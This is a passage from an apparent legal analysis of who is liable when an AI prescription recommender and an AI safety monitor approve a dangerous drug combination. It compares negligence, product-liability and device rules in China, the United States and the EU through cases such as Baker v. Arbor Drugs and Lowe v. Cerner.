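The court treated the AI as a service, not a product, so the man had to prove that the company was at fault for the false information. The judges reasoned that generated text is not usually highly dangerous, that the company could not fully foresee or control each answer, and that liability without fault might hold back the industry. They found that the company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to improve accuracy. The man also had not shown that the false answer caused him any loss.

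These reasons carry less weight for a clinical monitor, because a wrong verdict on a prescription can kill and the monitor's maker has chosen a narrow task that it can test in advance. Article 1223 also applies if the monitor is a medical device, whatever rule governs a general chatbot. The ruling is more useful to the maker of a monitor that is not a device, particularly if the maker disclosed that the monitor did not check drug interactions. Other Chinese courts do not have to follow the ruling.

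### The running case in a Chinese hospital

If the woman had contacted the hospital online, the physician should have ended the consultation before choosing an antibiotic, because her pain on urination was a new problem. Article 18 of the 2022 rules requires a doctor to end an online consultation and send the patient to a physical clinic if the patient's condition has changed or the visit turns out to be a first consultation. Breaching this rule would count against the hospital, but that would not by itself prove the breach harmed her, because a doctor in a clinic might have prescribed the same tablets.

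In either setting, the family would have a strong claim under Article 1221, because the interaction is in standard references and the physician had access to the patient's drug list. The pharmacist's review strengthens the claim. If the hospital's pharmacist signed only because software had found no problem, the family could cite the duty to check every item. If the software had no rule on trimethoprim and spironolactone, they could cite the hospital's duty to write or confirm the rules. The hospital would pay in both cases, so the family would not have to prove which employee was more to blame.

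The emergency potassium result would help establish whether the treatment caused her death. A court would probably ask medical experts how much the treatment contributed compared with her heart and kidney disease, and their estimate could reduce the award.

Claims against the makers depend on facts the family would struggle to obtain. If the monitor was a medical device and its maker sold it as a check on drug safety, its failure to stop a well-known interaction looks like a defect, and the family could claim from the maker or the hospital. If the monitor lacked a required registration, the hospital would also face consequences for using it. If the monitor checked only ethics, was not a device and worked as its maker promised, the maker would probably owe nothing. The recommender's maker is more likely to be liable because its product proposed the dangerous drug, but the family would still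 need to show either that the recommender was a device or that its maker was careless.

The physician and the pharmacist could still face discipline from their employer or the health authorities. This would be harsher on the pharmacist than on the physician if the hospital had set up the work so that software approved nearly everything and the pharmacist's electronic signature followed.

China is more specific than the United States and the EU about which professional is responsible for an automated check of a prescription, and under its Civil Code the family's claim is against the hospital. American device rules depend more on whether a clinician can review the basis for the software's advice, while European rules depend more on the maker's intended purpose for the software. All three systems can leave an ethics-only monitor largely unregulated, and none of the rules described here requires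 its maker to publish how often it misses a problem.

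## Negligence claims against clinicians, hospitals and pharmacies

In the United States, the woman's family would probably begin with a negligence claim, whatever regulators required of the two products. They would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage against each party they sued. *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc* (Jansen, 1996), a Michigan case about prescription-checking software, sets out these four elements and is the closest precedent for the running case.

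### The four elements in the running case

The physician and the hospital owed the woman a duty of care because she was a patient. The pharmacist's duty is less certain. *Establishing a Patient-Pharmacist Relationship* (Karwaki, 2021) reports that American courts continue to emphasize that pharmacists have no duty to warn patients about the dangers of prescription drugs. Karwaki wants legislators to recognize the patient-pharmacist relationship in statute, because the courts' position can leave patients without compensation when a pharmacist fails to warn them.

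The family could allege several breaches by the physician, such as choosing this antibiotic, not reading the drug list or not ordering a potassium test. A breach supports their claim only if it caused the death, and a potassium test before prescribing might not have changed the physician's decision. The family could argue more strongly that a careful physician would have chosen another antibiotic or tested the patient's potassium a few days into treatment.

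Courts usually ask whether the breach more likely than not caused the harm. Statistics alone might not be enough. If a drug multiplies the risk of death by r, and nothing else explains the difference, then:

share of deaths among its users that the drug caused = (r − 1) / r

The Ontario study's main estimate for sudden death, about 2.5, gives 60%, which is above the 50% threshold. Its estimate after closer matching, 1.94, gives 48%, just below the threshold. The emergency blood sample is therefore the family's best evidence, because it shows what happened to this patient rather than to patients on average.

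Damage is easy to prove when a patient has died, but most of the bad advice a monitor approves injures no one and so can't support a negligence claim. A physician who signs 99 dangerous prescriptions without hurting anyone owes nothing. Mello notes in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* that even when negligence does injure patients, few injuries become claims, and that some patients' cases attract lawyers more than others. A retired woman of 74 with heart failure has no lost earnings, so a lawyer who works for a share of the award might turn down her case even if it is strong.

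### Following or rejecting AI advice

Mello and Guha (2024) explain in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* that a patient who sues a physician over AI advice must show that the decision to follow or depart from it was unreasonable. Courts have traditionally judged physicians by custom, meaning what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would do in similar circumstances. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of US law are influential but not binding, adopted a stricter test based on what similar providers regard as competent. Mello quotes its reasoning: "It should be no defense that many other providers render similarly deficient care."

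The choice of test could decide a case in which a physician with forty approved recommendations to sign in one morning signs one without opening the drug list. If most physicians in that position do the same, the physician might not be liable under the custom-based test. Under the newer test, the family's expert could testify that the common practice is itself substandard.

According to *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), legal scholars have argued that physicians increase their liability by following AI advice that departs from standard care. Rejecting advice is also risky, because the record then contains a warning that the physician overruled. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that mock juries have been harsher on radiologists in that position.

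In the running case, the physician's lawyer would argue that the advice was standard because the antibiotic is a common treatment for a urinary infection. The family's lawyer would respond that it was risky for this patient. The family's argument seems stronger, because the standard of care depends on the circumstances, and her kidney disease and use of spironolactone were in her record.

Mello and Guha note that AI systems perform differently for different groups, so it can be hard for patients to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for them. That difficulty matters less in this case because the physician needed to know only about two common drugs, not about the AI.

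### What a monitor's approval proves

No court appears to have ruled on whether approval by a second AI system protects a physician. Such approval is very unlikely to be a complete defence, because negligence law has no general rule that excuses a careless decision if software approved it.

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a 2023 Alabama case, supports the same conclusion. Physicians followed a heart-screening program that classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and the patient died weeks later. Mello and Guha report that the claim against the physicians could go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinized the software's result or reached the right answer independently. The ruling decided only whether the claim could proceed, and the case involved one program with no monitor. But if physicians may have to check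 a program's output, a monitor's approval of that output is unlikely to remove the need.

An approval can still be evidence of care. The jury has to consider what a reasonable colleague would have done in the same circumstances, and the approval on the screen was one of those circumstances. Its weight depends on what the physician knew about it:

- If the hospital had told its physicians that the monitor checked drug interactions, and had shown them good test results, relying on it would look fairly reasonable.
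- If the screen showed only "approved" and nobody had explained what that covered, the approval would do little for the physician, though it would strengthen the claim against the hospital.
- If the physician knew that the monitor checked only ethics, the approval would be no evidence of care about potassium.

The approval could also weaken the physician's defense. If the hospital's log showed that the physician signed four seconds after the approval appeared, the family would argue that nobody had read the record. *AI in Health Care* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that providers who "rubber stamp" AI assessments without independent clinical judgment risk negligence claims. Kenneth Rashbaum, a lawyer who has defended malpractice cases for more than 25 years, told The Hospitalist that relying too much on AI suggestions is a pressing legal danger.

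Mello advises hospitals to document why clinicians accept or reject a recommendation. A note such as "on spironolactone, recheck potassium on day three" would be good evidence of judgment, while a checked box labelled "agree with monitor" would prove almost nothing. A physician who had stopped to write that note might also have saved the patient.

### Baker v. Arbor Drugs

Robert Baker took Parnate, an antidepressant that can cause severe complications when combined with certain foods and drugs. In February 1992 he saw a doctor about a cold. The doctor's notes recorded the Parnate, and Baker told his wife that he had mentioned it twice. The doctor still prescribed an antibiotic and the decongestant Tavist-D. Baker took the prescriptions to the Arbor Drugs store that had filled his Parnate prescription eleven days earlier.

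The pharmacy's computer system, Arbortech Plus, detected the interaction. The pharmacist, Penelope Serafim, testified that she never saw the warning, probably because a technician had overridden it. She was sure the computer had found the interaction because an "I" appeared next to the price on the label. She knew nobody should take the two drugs together and said she would not have filled the prescription had she known about the Parnate. Baker took the decongestant and had a stroke that evening. He and his wife sued in June. In July he killed himself, leaving a note that gave the stroke as one of his reasons, and his widow continued the case.

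The doctor and the medical centre settled out of court. The trial judge then dismissed all the claims against the pharmacy, Arbor Drugs, holding that it had no duty and that any liability lay with the doctor. On appeal, Arbor Drugs relied on earlier Michigan decisions holding that a pharmacist who correctly fills a proper prescription is generally not liable, and has no duty to warn of side effects or monitor a customer's drug use.

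The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in 1996. Jansen wrote for the court that earlier decisions had left open what happens when a pharmacist fills two incompatible prescriptions. Arbor Drugs had installed Arbortech Plus, used it to check customers' drugs and advertised that it did so. In one commercial, the company named two drugs that could be dangerous together, asked how to avoid harmful interactions and answered, "Simple." The court held that Arbor Drugs had thereby voluntarily assumed a duty to use the technology with due care, so it did not need to settle the general question.

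The court also revived two claims about the advertising. A jury could find that the company had violated Michigan's consumer protection law by misrepresenting its service. It could also find fraud, because Serafim's supervisor had testified that the system was very new, still in testing and incomplete while the company was advertising it. Baker knew the dangers of Parnate and had used the same store for more than a year, which was evidence that he had relied on the promise.

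The judges sent the case back to the trial court, so they did not decide whether Arbor Drugs had been careless. Arbortech Plus detected the danger, but the warning never reached the person who could have acted on it, so the case did not involve a monitor that wrongly approved a prescription. *Baker* therefore supports a duty to use a monitor carefully, but it does not make anyone liable for harm that a carefully used monitor misses.

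The monitor in the running case gave no warning for anyone to override. To rely on *Baker*, the family would have to show that staff used the monitor carelessly, for example by switching off its drug-safety check or giving it an incomplete record. The advertising matters less for the hospital than it did for Arbor Drugs, because a hospital already owes its patients a duty of care.

### How far a pharmacy's duty extends

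Other courts have kept assumed duties narrow, as in two Illinois cases that the Florida District Court of Appeal cited alongside *Baker* in *Sanderson v. Eckerd Corp* (2001). In *Frye v. Medicare-Glaser*, a pharmacist attached one of three warning labels that a computer had suggested. The label was correct, and the pharmacist had no duty to attach the others. In *Kasin v. Osco Drug*, a pharmacy that listed some of a drug's side effects did not assume a duty to list them all.

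By this reasoning, a pharmacy's undertaking to check consent and confidentiality does not extend to checking potassium. But the pharmacy would struggle to argue this if it had advertised its monitor as a guarantee of safe prescriptions.

*Sanderson* concerned a driver who hit a tree and died, and a pharmacy that had allegedly advertised a computer system to detect drug interactions. One opinion in the case found the complaint inadequate, partly because it did not allege that the pharmacist had begun the advertised check and done it carelessly (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2001). On that view, a pharmacy that advertises a check and never runs it could be harder to sue for negligence than one that runs it badly, though it might still face a claim over the advertisement.

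A pharmacist may have duties that do not depend on advertising. Florida Administrative Code's *Prospective Drug Use Review* (1993) requires pharmacists to review each prescription for drug interactions and for drugs unsuited to the patient's illnesses, then take appropriate steps to resolve any problem. A family could cite a rule like this as evidence of what a careful pharmacist does. Barclay Damon's *Pharmacists Now Have a Broader Duty to Take Additional Measures* (2016) describes the *Abrams* case, in which the court held that a pharmacist must do more than fill a prescription accurately if it is clearly contraindicated. The defendant, CVS, still won because its experts showed that its pharmacist had filled the prescription accurately and that it was not clearly contraindicated.

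The pharmacist in the running case could face the same argument between experts. Reference books warn about combining trimethoprim and spironolactone, but pharmacists do dispense them together. The claim would be strongest if the pharmacy's records also listed the patient's kidney disease, or if its own software had warned about the combination and someone had dismissed the warning. A dismissed warning would make the case very close to *Baker*.

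### Mello and Guha's review of software injuries

Because there are so few judgments about medical AI, Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, also studied injuries involving ordinary software. They collected judicial opinions, then added news reports, legal newsletters, scholarly articles and jury verdicts, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Examining the Liability Risk Surrounding Artificial Intelligence Tools in the Healthcare Environment* (2024). They reviewed 803 cases in all and analysed 51 in which software errors had led to physical injury, inside or outside health care. In these cases there was a "human in the loop", as Dinerstein, in *When A.I. Fails Patients, Who's Accountable?*, notes. The medical cases fell into three groups:

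| What went wrong | Whom patients sue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Software for managing care or resources was defective, or a hospital maintained it badly | The developer, the hospital or both | In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the hospital had allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope |
| Clinicians consulted software that gave a wrong answer | The clinicians, the developer or both | *Sampson*, over the heart-screening program |
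| Software inside a device malfunctioned, or staff handled it wrongly | Physicians, hospitals and makers | In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, an error in reprogramming an infusion pump led to a lethal dose of morphine |

The first group also includes *Lowe v. Cerner*, a claim over drug-management software. The running case belongs mainly to the second group, but a claim about how the hospital set up its monitor would resemble *Ambrose*.

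Mello and Guha call the signals from this case law "somewhat faint". Many defendants also settle, so counting judgments doesn't show how often physicians pay, or how much. In *Baker*, for example, the person who wrote the dangerous prescription settled, so the published opinion concerns only the pharmacy.

The review suggests that old software cases will influence new AI cases, since courts did not appear to distinguish AI from conventional software. Relying on the older cases could mislead a judge, because a hospital can find a missing rule in conventional software much more easily than a gap in a language model.

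### Suits since the review

The law has not become much clearer since 2024. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* reports that there is still little case law on duty, causation or how to divide liability when patients sue over AI tools. None of the recent suits described here concerns a monitor that approved another system's advice.

Several of these suits target makers instead of clinicians. *Winters v. OpenAI*, which a pastor filed in California in July 2026 over advice from ChatGPT, names the company and its chief executive as defendants, according to ArentFox Schiff. Two people who had strokes after operations with an AI-assisted navigation system are suing in Texas, Reuters reports in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. One of them alleges that the system misinformed her surgeon about the position of an instrument,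 and a court filing in her suit describes the surgeon as a "nonparty", according to the AI Incident Database. The companies deny that their product caused the injury. The parties to a federal suit in Texas over AI-guided surgical tools were still disputing evidence in February 2026, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026).

These suits do not show that clinicians are safe from negligence claims. The pastor was using a chatbot by himself, and a surgeon who receives a false position during an operation has little chance to check it. The physician in the running case, however, could have opened the drug list with one click.

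In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products they used as intended injure patients. Its policy would make hospitals and other organizations responsible when a product they require leads to harmful errors, according to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The association points out that AI advice can look plausible while resting on incomplete laboratory results, and that the physician may be unable to verify the inputs. It also argues that physicians don't control much of AI development and deployment, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

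The association represents physicians, but it is right that a hospital that requires its staff to use a monitor should be held responsible for that decision. The proposed shield is harder to apply to the running case. If the recommender's instructions required the physician to review the record independently, a physician who signed without reading it did not use the product as intended. A shield broad enough to cover that signature would also weaken physicians' incentive to check the drug list.

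### The hospital's own negligence

A hospital can be liable for its own carelessness as well as its employees' mistakes. In ArentFox Schiff's view, an institution that authorizes AI-assisted tools takes on a duty to ensure those tools meet the standard of care.

Mello illustrates the problem with an invented patient, Mr. Park. His hospital uses an AI tool that scans records every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool is more accurate than the risk calculator that nurses used before. The tool sends no alert for Mr. Park, whose readings were already unusual because of his illnesses and recent surgery, and he dies. Mello asks what the hospital had told the nurses about the tool's performance, and whether it should have told them to use the tool only alongside their existing screening.

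The hospital in the running case could make a similar argument about averages. In the earlier illustration, harmful recommendations reaching patients fell from 20 to 7 per thousand with a monitor, even though physicians became less careful. That is a good answer to the accusation that the hospital should never have bought a monitor, but it doesn't justify running the monitor without an ordinary interaction check.

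Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals decide how closely to watch each tool by considering how likely it is to be wrong, how likely someone is to catch the error, how much harm could follow and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The last factor measures the hospital's legal exposure, not the danger to patients. The other three justify paying close attention to a monitor that approves prescriptions for rushed physicians. Dinerstein doubts that busy physicians have a real chance to catch errors, and thinks hospitals will need to monitor risky tools more comprehensively.

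A careless decision by the hospital still has to have caused the death. The table applies that requirement to the running case.

| Possible breach by the hospital | Evidence the family would need | Whether it caused the death |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing:** it bought an ethics-only monitor to replace its interaction alerts | Purchase documents and alert settings | Very probably, since ordinary alerts cover this interaction |
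| **Configuring:** it left the medication list out of the data feed | A copy of what the monitor received | Probably, if the monitor stops the prescription when it has the full list |
| **Updating:** it failed to install a newer version | Version records and the maker's notices | Only if the newer version would have caught this pair of drugs |
| **Auditing:** it never sampled approved recommendations | Audit plans and results | Doubtful, because a sample of 100 approvals would usually contain one harmful recommendation or none |
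| **Ignoring logs:** it had records of high potassium in earlier patients on both drugs | Incident reports and laboratory data | Probably, if acting on them would have led to a rule against the combination |

Correlated errors among AI monitors can help a hospital defend against a negligence claim. Suppose the family argues that a careful hospital would have added a second monitor. The family must show that this monitor would more likely than not have caught the error. If the illustrative monitors' errors were independent, the second would probably have caught what the first missed, and the family would meet that test. At the correlation researchers measured among three leading models, it would catch only about 35% of those misses, and the family would fail. The more alike the products on the market are, the harder it is to prove that buying another would have prevented the harm.

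The family could run the alternative setup on the woman's actual record instead of relying on averages, but only if the hospital has kept the inputs and can still run the same versions of the software. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello advises hospitals to document carefully which model version they use. Documentation alone may not be enough, since a vendor can retire an old model, and Dinerstein asks how hospitals will preserve copies of outdated software.

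A hospital's records can help prove negligence as well as disprove it. The letter "I" on Baker's label proved that the computer had detected the danger. Failing to look for dangers is not a reliable defence, because a hospital is also negligent if it should have known of one. But the law still gives hospitals some reason to measure and record as little as possible. According to Stanford HAI, Mello thinks that a poor, opaque model may be less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that people can understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm.

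Whether a court treats the hospital's mistake as malpractice or ordinary negligence can also matter. Many states restrict malpractice claims, for example by requiring an expert's statement at the start or capping damages. Mello and Guha explain that the patients in *Ambrose* could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software managed administrative functions. The family would argue that leaving a drug list out of a data feed is an administrative error. The hospital could reply that deciding what a prescription monitor checks is a clinical judgment.

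### Fault-based claims in Europe

In Europe, fault-based claims depend mainly on national law, so the answer in the running case may vary by country. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* argues that patients injured by opaque medical AI are unlikely to win such claims, because they may be unable to identify anyone who breached a duty of care. The European Commission's proposed directive on AI liability relied on existing duties and would not have created new ones, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The woman's family would have an easier claim than many patients, because they could accuse the physician of overlooking a well-known interaction without explaining how either AI system worked. A claim that the hospital chose or configured the monitor carelessly would be harder, because national courts have had little opportunity to decide what care a hospital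 must take with one.

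## Claims against the makers of the recommender and the monitor

The family could also sue the two companies that made the AI systems. Such a claim depends mainly on what was wrong with the product. Many US states hold a maker liable for a defective product even if the maker was careful, but others, including Virginia, require proof of negligence. New EU rules, which cover products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, do not require such proof.

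### Design, warnings and the physician in between

In a design-defect claim, the family alleges that the product's design was unreasonably dangerous. Many states also require the family to show that a safer design was feasible. The family can point to a cheap lookup table that blocks trimethoprim for anyone on spironolactone.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the family alleges that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn users. For example, the recommender's maker may have tested its product on very few patients with kidney disease, or the monitor's maker may have known that its product did not check drug interactions.

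Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices can usually defend against a failure-to-warn claim by showing that they warned the physician. Under this "learned intermediary" defence, the maker need not warn the patient, because the physician weighs the risks for her. It would then not help the woman's family to show that she didn't know about the monitor, but the maker must still get the warning to someone who can use it. If the maker mentioned the missing interaction check only in a manual that went to the hospital's purchasing office, the physician who saw "approved" on the screen never got the warning. The defence is also hard to apply to agents like those in ADVOCATE, ARPA-H's heart-failure programme, because many of their decisions would not go through a physician.

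### Whether software is a product

Strict liability applies to products, so makers often argue that software is a service or mere information. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) reports that most US decisions suggest computerized information is not a product, but that the debate is far from settled.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows where courts might draw the line between products and ideas. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails might also count as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company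 Character Technologies over the design of its app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

A monitor seems closer to an aeronautical chart than to an encyclopedia, because the physician uses the word "approved" to decide whether to sign and doesn't read it for its ideas.

### When FDA approval bars the claim

Federal law forbids states to set medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Whether this blocks a patient's lawsuit depends mostly on how the device reached the market.

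*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most demanding review, in which it examines whether a device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court held that the approval set federal requirements for that device, and that a jury could not effectively require a different design or label. A patient can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law gives a remedy for the same conduct.

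Most devices go through a less demanding process called clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed design claims against the maker of a cleared pacemaker that had failed, because the FDA had reviewed the device for equivalence and had not set safety requirements for its design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on an approval and 20 on a clearance.

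Neither product's maker in the running case would have much protection from a patient's claims. If the recommender is on sale because the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules, or the monitor is not a device at all, the maker has no approval to invoke, so a company that avoids review gives up its best defence. If ADVOCATE's agents received premarket approval, by contrast, a patient could lose most claims against their makers and have to rely on a claim against the health system.

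### Lowe v. Cerner

The closest American case about clinical software is the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnea, had his gallbladder removed at a Virginia hospital in April 2016. His surgeon, Alexandria Booth, wanted a device to measure his blood oxygen continuously afterwards and sound an alarm if it fell. The court's account of what happened when she ordered it takes the view of the evidence most favourable to his family.

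Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m. in software made by Cerner and chose "once" from a menu. That choice moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had adopted to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m., and the hospital could not change this display. A second screen showed the correct time in the last of 30 orders, but the software let Booth sign all 30 without opening each one, and she did. The next morning she found Taylor, who had suffered brain damage, unresponsive.

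Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner. The appeals court reversed by two votes to one and sent the negligent design and failure-to-warn claims back for trial.

The government safety certification of Cerner's software did not defeat the claim, because Virginia law also lets a claimant rely on industry standards or on what users reasonably expect. One of Lowe's experts said the software had a fault listed in a usability standard for health records as "Inadequate Feedback About Automation". A monitor that displays only "approved" arguably has the same fault.

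The majority also held that Lowe did not have to rule out mistakes by the surgeon, the nurses or the hospital. Several negligent parties can each be liable for one injury. To avoid liability by blaming someone else, Cerner would have to prove that its own conduct had not contributed "in the slightest degree". In the running case, a maker would find it hard to prove this just by pointing out that the physician never opened the drug list.

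One complaint was enough for the warning claim to go to a jury. In 2009 a physician at another hospital told Cerner that the software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day. The complaint mentioned no injury, but the judges thought the danger was apparent. By that reasoning, if one hospital told a monitor's maker about an approved prescription and a high potassium result, the maker could no longer say it had no notice.

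Judge Wilkinson dissented. He called it a "many hands" case in which the maker's role was remote. Staff had missed a duplicate handwritten order for the same device and skipped a scheduled check of Taylor's vital signs, so they might have overlooked a correct order too. The hospital had also used the software for six years without a mishap. These are good points for a jury, and the majority did not decide that Cerner was liable. The majority's opinion is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts.

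### Sampson v. HeartWise

The software company fared better than the physicians in the Alabama case described in the previous section. The clinic that screened Joshua Sampson, 29, ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise. According to the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, HeartWise's staff entered the measurements into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal", and no independent doctor reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

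Sampson's widow, Alicia, lost her negligence claim against HeartWise. The court accepted that a mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. But the licence agreement left final decisions about care to the clinic, so HeartWise was responsible only for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's criteria. She had alleged no error in either. Her complaint was about diagnosis, which was the doctors' job. Her own cardiology expert said that the program was built for people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it on her husband. She argued on appeal that the program was badly designed, but she had not said so in her complaint.

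The woman's family should therefore challenge the monitor's criteria and design directly, supported by an expert who has tested them. If they instead accuse the monitor's maker of treating her badly, the maker can answer that her treatment was the physician's responsibility.

Alicia Sampson's fraud claim against HeartWise survived because there was evidence that the family had looked at the company's website before booking. HeartWise had not argued to the trial judge that its advertising was true, so the court did not consider that question. Such a claim would probably fail in the running case because the woman had never heard of the monitor.

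The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, but on the procedural ground that those defendants had never properly asked the trial judge to dismiss the claims. The decision is therefore weak authority on how carefully a physician must check software.

### Whether the monitor's maker owes the patient anything

The monitor's maker will say that it prescribed nothing and dealt only with the hospital. American courts have a rule for such cases, section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of US law that many states follow. It applies when a company provides a service to a customer and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect somebody else. If the company is careless and that person suffers physical harm, the company can be liable in any of three situations:

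- **Its carelessness increased the risk.** Courts often compare the risk with what it would have been without the service. A monitor that catches nothing leaves the risk unchanged unless people relax because of it, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment seem to have done when their checker stayed silent.
- **It took over a duty that its customer owed.** The maker would reply that the hospital kept its physician and pharmacist, so the monitor only added to their checks. Many courts accept that reply.
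- **The customer or the injured person relied on it.** This is the family's best argument if the hospital switched off its ordinary interaction alerts because the maker had promised that the monitor would replace them.

The family would still have to prove carelessness. One wrong approval does not prove it, because even a carefully made monitor will miss some cases, but test results could. A company would look careless if it knew that its monitor, like MedGuard, did little better than guessing on drug interactions and sold it as a drug-safety check without disclosing this.

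The rule also reaches only the service the company agreed to provide. The maker of an ethics-only monitor never undertook to check potassium.

Courts have applied similar reasoning to organisations that certify products. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court let a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher pursue a negligence claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had helped persuade her to buy them. She could claim for negligent misrepresentation but not strict liability, because the publisher had neither made nor sold the shoes.

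A monitor's maker is more exposed to liability than these certifiers in two ways. The monitor checked this woman's prescription, whereas a certifier approves a design and never sees the item that hurts someone. The maker also sold the monitor, so it could not use the publisher's defense to strict liability if a court treats software as a product. But the *Hanberry* buyer had seen the seal herself. This woman never saw the monitor's approval, so her family would have to rely on the hospital's or the physician's trust in the monitor.

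### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

A state can act on misleading accuracy claims before anyone is hurt. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General accused the company of making false and misleading statements about accuracy and safety, and said at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data in real time (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024).

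The agreement required no payment, according to Healthcare Dive, and Pieces maintains that its error rate was accurate. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the terms. According to the HIPAA Journal, the agreement requires Pieces to disclose known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products and the risks to patients. The agreement lasts five years, though the state may end it earlier.

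A severe error rate below one in 100,000 is very hard to establish, because reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to support it with 95% confidence. A duty to disclose limitations could also stop a monitor's maker from advertising the share of approvals that are sound while leaving out the miss rate. The Pieces agreement binds only one company and gives patients no compensation, but it shows other makers what a regulator may expect.

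### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon settle the argument in the EU over whether software is a product. It counts software as one, whether it runs in the hospital or in the cloud, and makes manufacturers liable for death or injury caused by a defect, even without proof of fault.

A monitor's maker might argue that an approval is only information, which is still not a product. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper by a reader who had a bad skin reaction after following a printed health tip (*Krone*, C-65/20). The argument is much weaker for a monitor, because the recitals (the explanatory part) of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) distinguish the content of files such as e-books from AI systems, which can cause damage when they run.

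A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The legislators' example is a smoke alarm. A monitor that a company sells to catch dangerous prescriptions closely fits this description. People may reasonably expect such a monitor to catch a drug interaction that is in the reference books. A miss is still not automatically a defect, because courts weigh all the circumstances and nobody can expect perfection. An ethics-only monitor has a different purpose, so the provision helps the family less.

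A careless signature by the physician would not reduce what a maker owes the family, and neither would a disclaimer in the maker's contract with the hospital. Under the recitals, a warning does not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes that people make through lack of concentration. If a third party's error contributed to the harm, the maker's liability to the injured person stays the same.

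The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use. A hospital that builds its own monitor could therefore face the same strict liability as a company, even though the device rules may exempt it from certification. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is also liable for injuries, so a vendor that puts its name on somebody else's model is still liable.

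### Disclosure and presumptions

The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the European Parliament and Council made each easier to prove for people who lack access to the technology. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, a court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This can include documents the maker has to compile for the purpose. The family could ask for the monitor's miss rate on drug interactions, and the maker could not refuse simply because it had not compiled the figures.

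Courts must presume a defect if the maker does not disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, courts must also presume that the defect caused the damage. When a case is excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

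A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. It would be hard to use here because the interaction is well known and anyone could have tested the monitor on it.

These tools apply only to claims over defective products. The Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, which would have offered similar help in fault-based claims. A family may therefore find it easier to get evidence from the company that made the monitor than from the hospital that misconfigured it.

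### Dates and national laws

A correction in May 2026 settled the starting date of the new rules, which cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still governs older products. If the woman in the running case had died in December 2026, it would probably govern both the recommender and the monitor. A later update could bring either product under the new rules, because a substantially modified product counts as new from the date of the modification. Replacing the language model inside a monitor might be a substantial modification.

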